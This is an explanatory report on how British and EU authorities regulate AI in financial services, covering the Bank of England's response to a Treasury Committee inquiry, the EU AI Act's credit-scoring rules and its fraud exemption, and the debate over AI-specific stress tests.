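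The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden writes in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, and that the Bank intends to build on them in 2026. The PRA has discussed the principles with banks' chief risk officers, including how they apply to overfitting, independent validation and monitoring of AI models.

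The FCA's expert group argues that many principles from frameworks such as the PRA's apply directly to models trained on artificial data. But the group's report is not FCA guidance, and following it doesn't show that a bank has complied with any rule.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings legal duties on testing, accuracy, robustness and documentation, but it exempts AI used to detect financial fraud from this category. The exemption matters most for models that detect dishonest loan applications, because their work is close to credit scoring. A lender that used one score both to detect lies and to judge whether an honest applicant could repay would be unwise to rely on the exemption. A bank's money-laundering detector doesn't assess creditworthiness, so it falls outside this category even without the exemption.

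### The British argument over AI stress tests

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the British Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. The committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach.

Breeden rejected that description in the Bank's reply of 1 April. She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable, particularly because nobody knows how AI will develop. But the Bank wanted to include AI in its existing programme. It was analysing a range of economic and market outcomes to inform its wider stress tests, and adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber defences and operations. It was also working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when they might all sell at once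 and deepen a crash.

According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary in *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA stressed in its reply its contact with industry, a "Supercharged Sandbox" where firms can experiment with AI, and a review of how AI will affect retail finance into the 2030s. The summary mentions no commitment to stress tests. Unlike a sandbox, which firms choose to use, a supervisor's stress test can also reach firms that would prefer not to be tested.

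CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent". She directed most of her criticism at the Treasury, which had not yet brought major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers.

The Bank has since moved closer to the Committee's position. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering such a test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed in November that its 2027 operational resilience stress test would include threats from advanced AI. The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous cyber incidents.

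This meets only part of the Committee's request, because the 2027 test concerns cyberattacks and disrupted services, while the Committee asked about market shocks. Neither kind of test would measure whether a bank's detector flags a new fraud. For example, a bank could keep its payment system running throughout a simulated cyberattack and still approve every purchase by a hijacked shopping agent.

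Breeden mentions that a joint taskforce of authorities and firms has published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. A bank's fraud team could extend one of these scenarios beyond the break-in, write down what the intruders would do with the stolen access, and run the resulting payments through the bank's detector.
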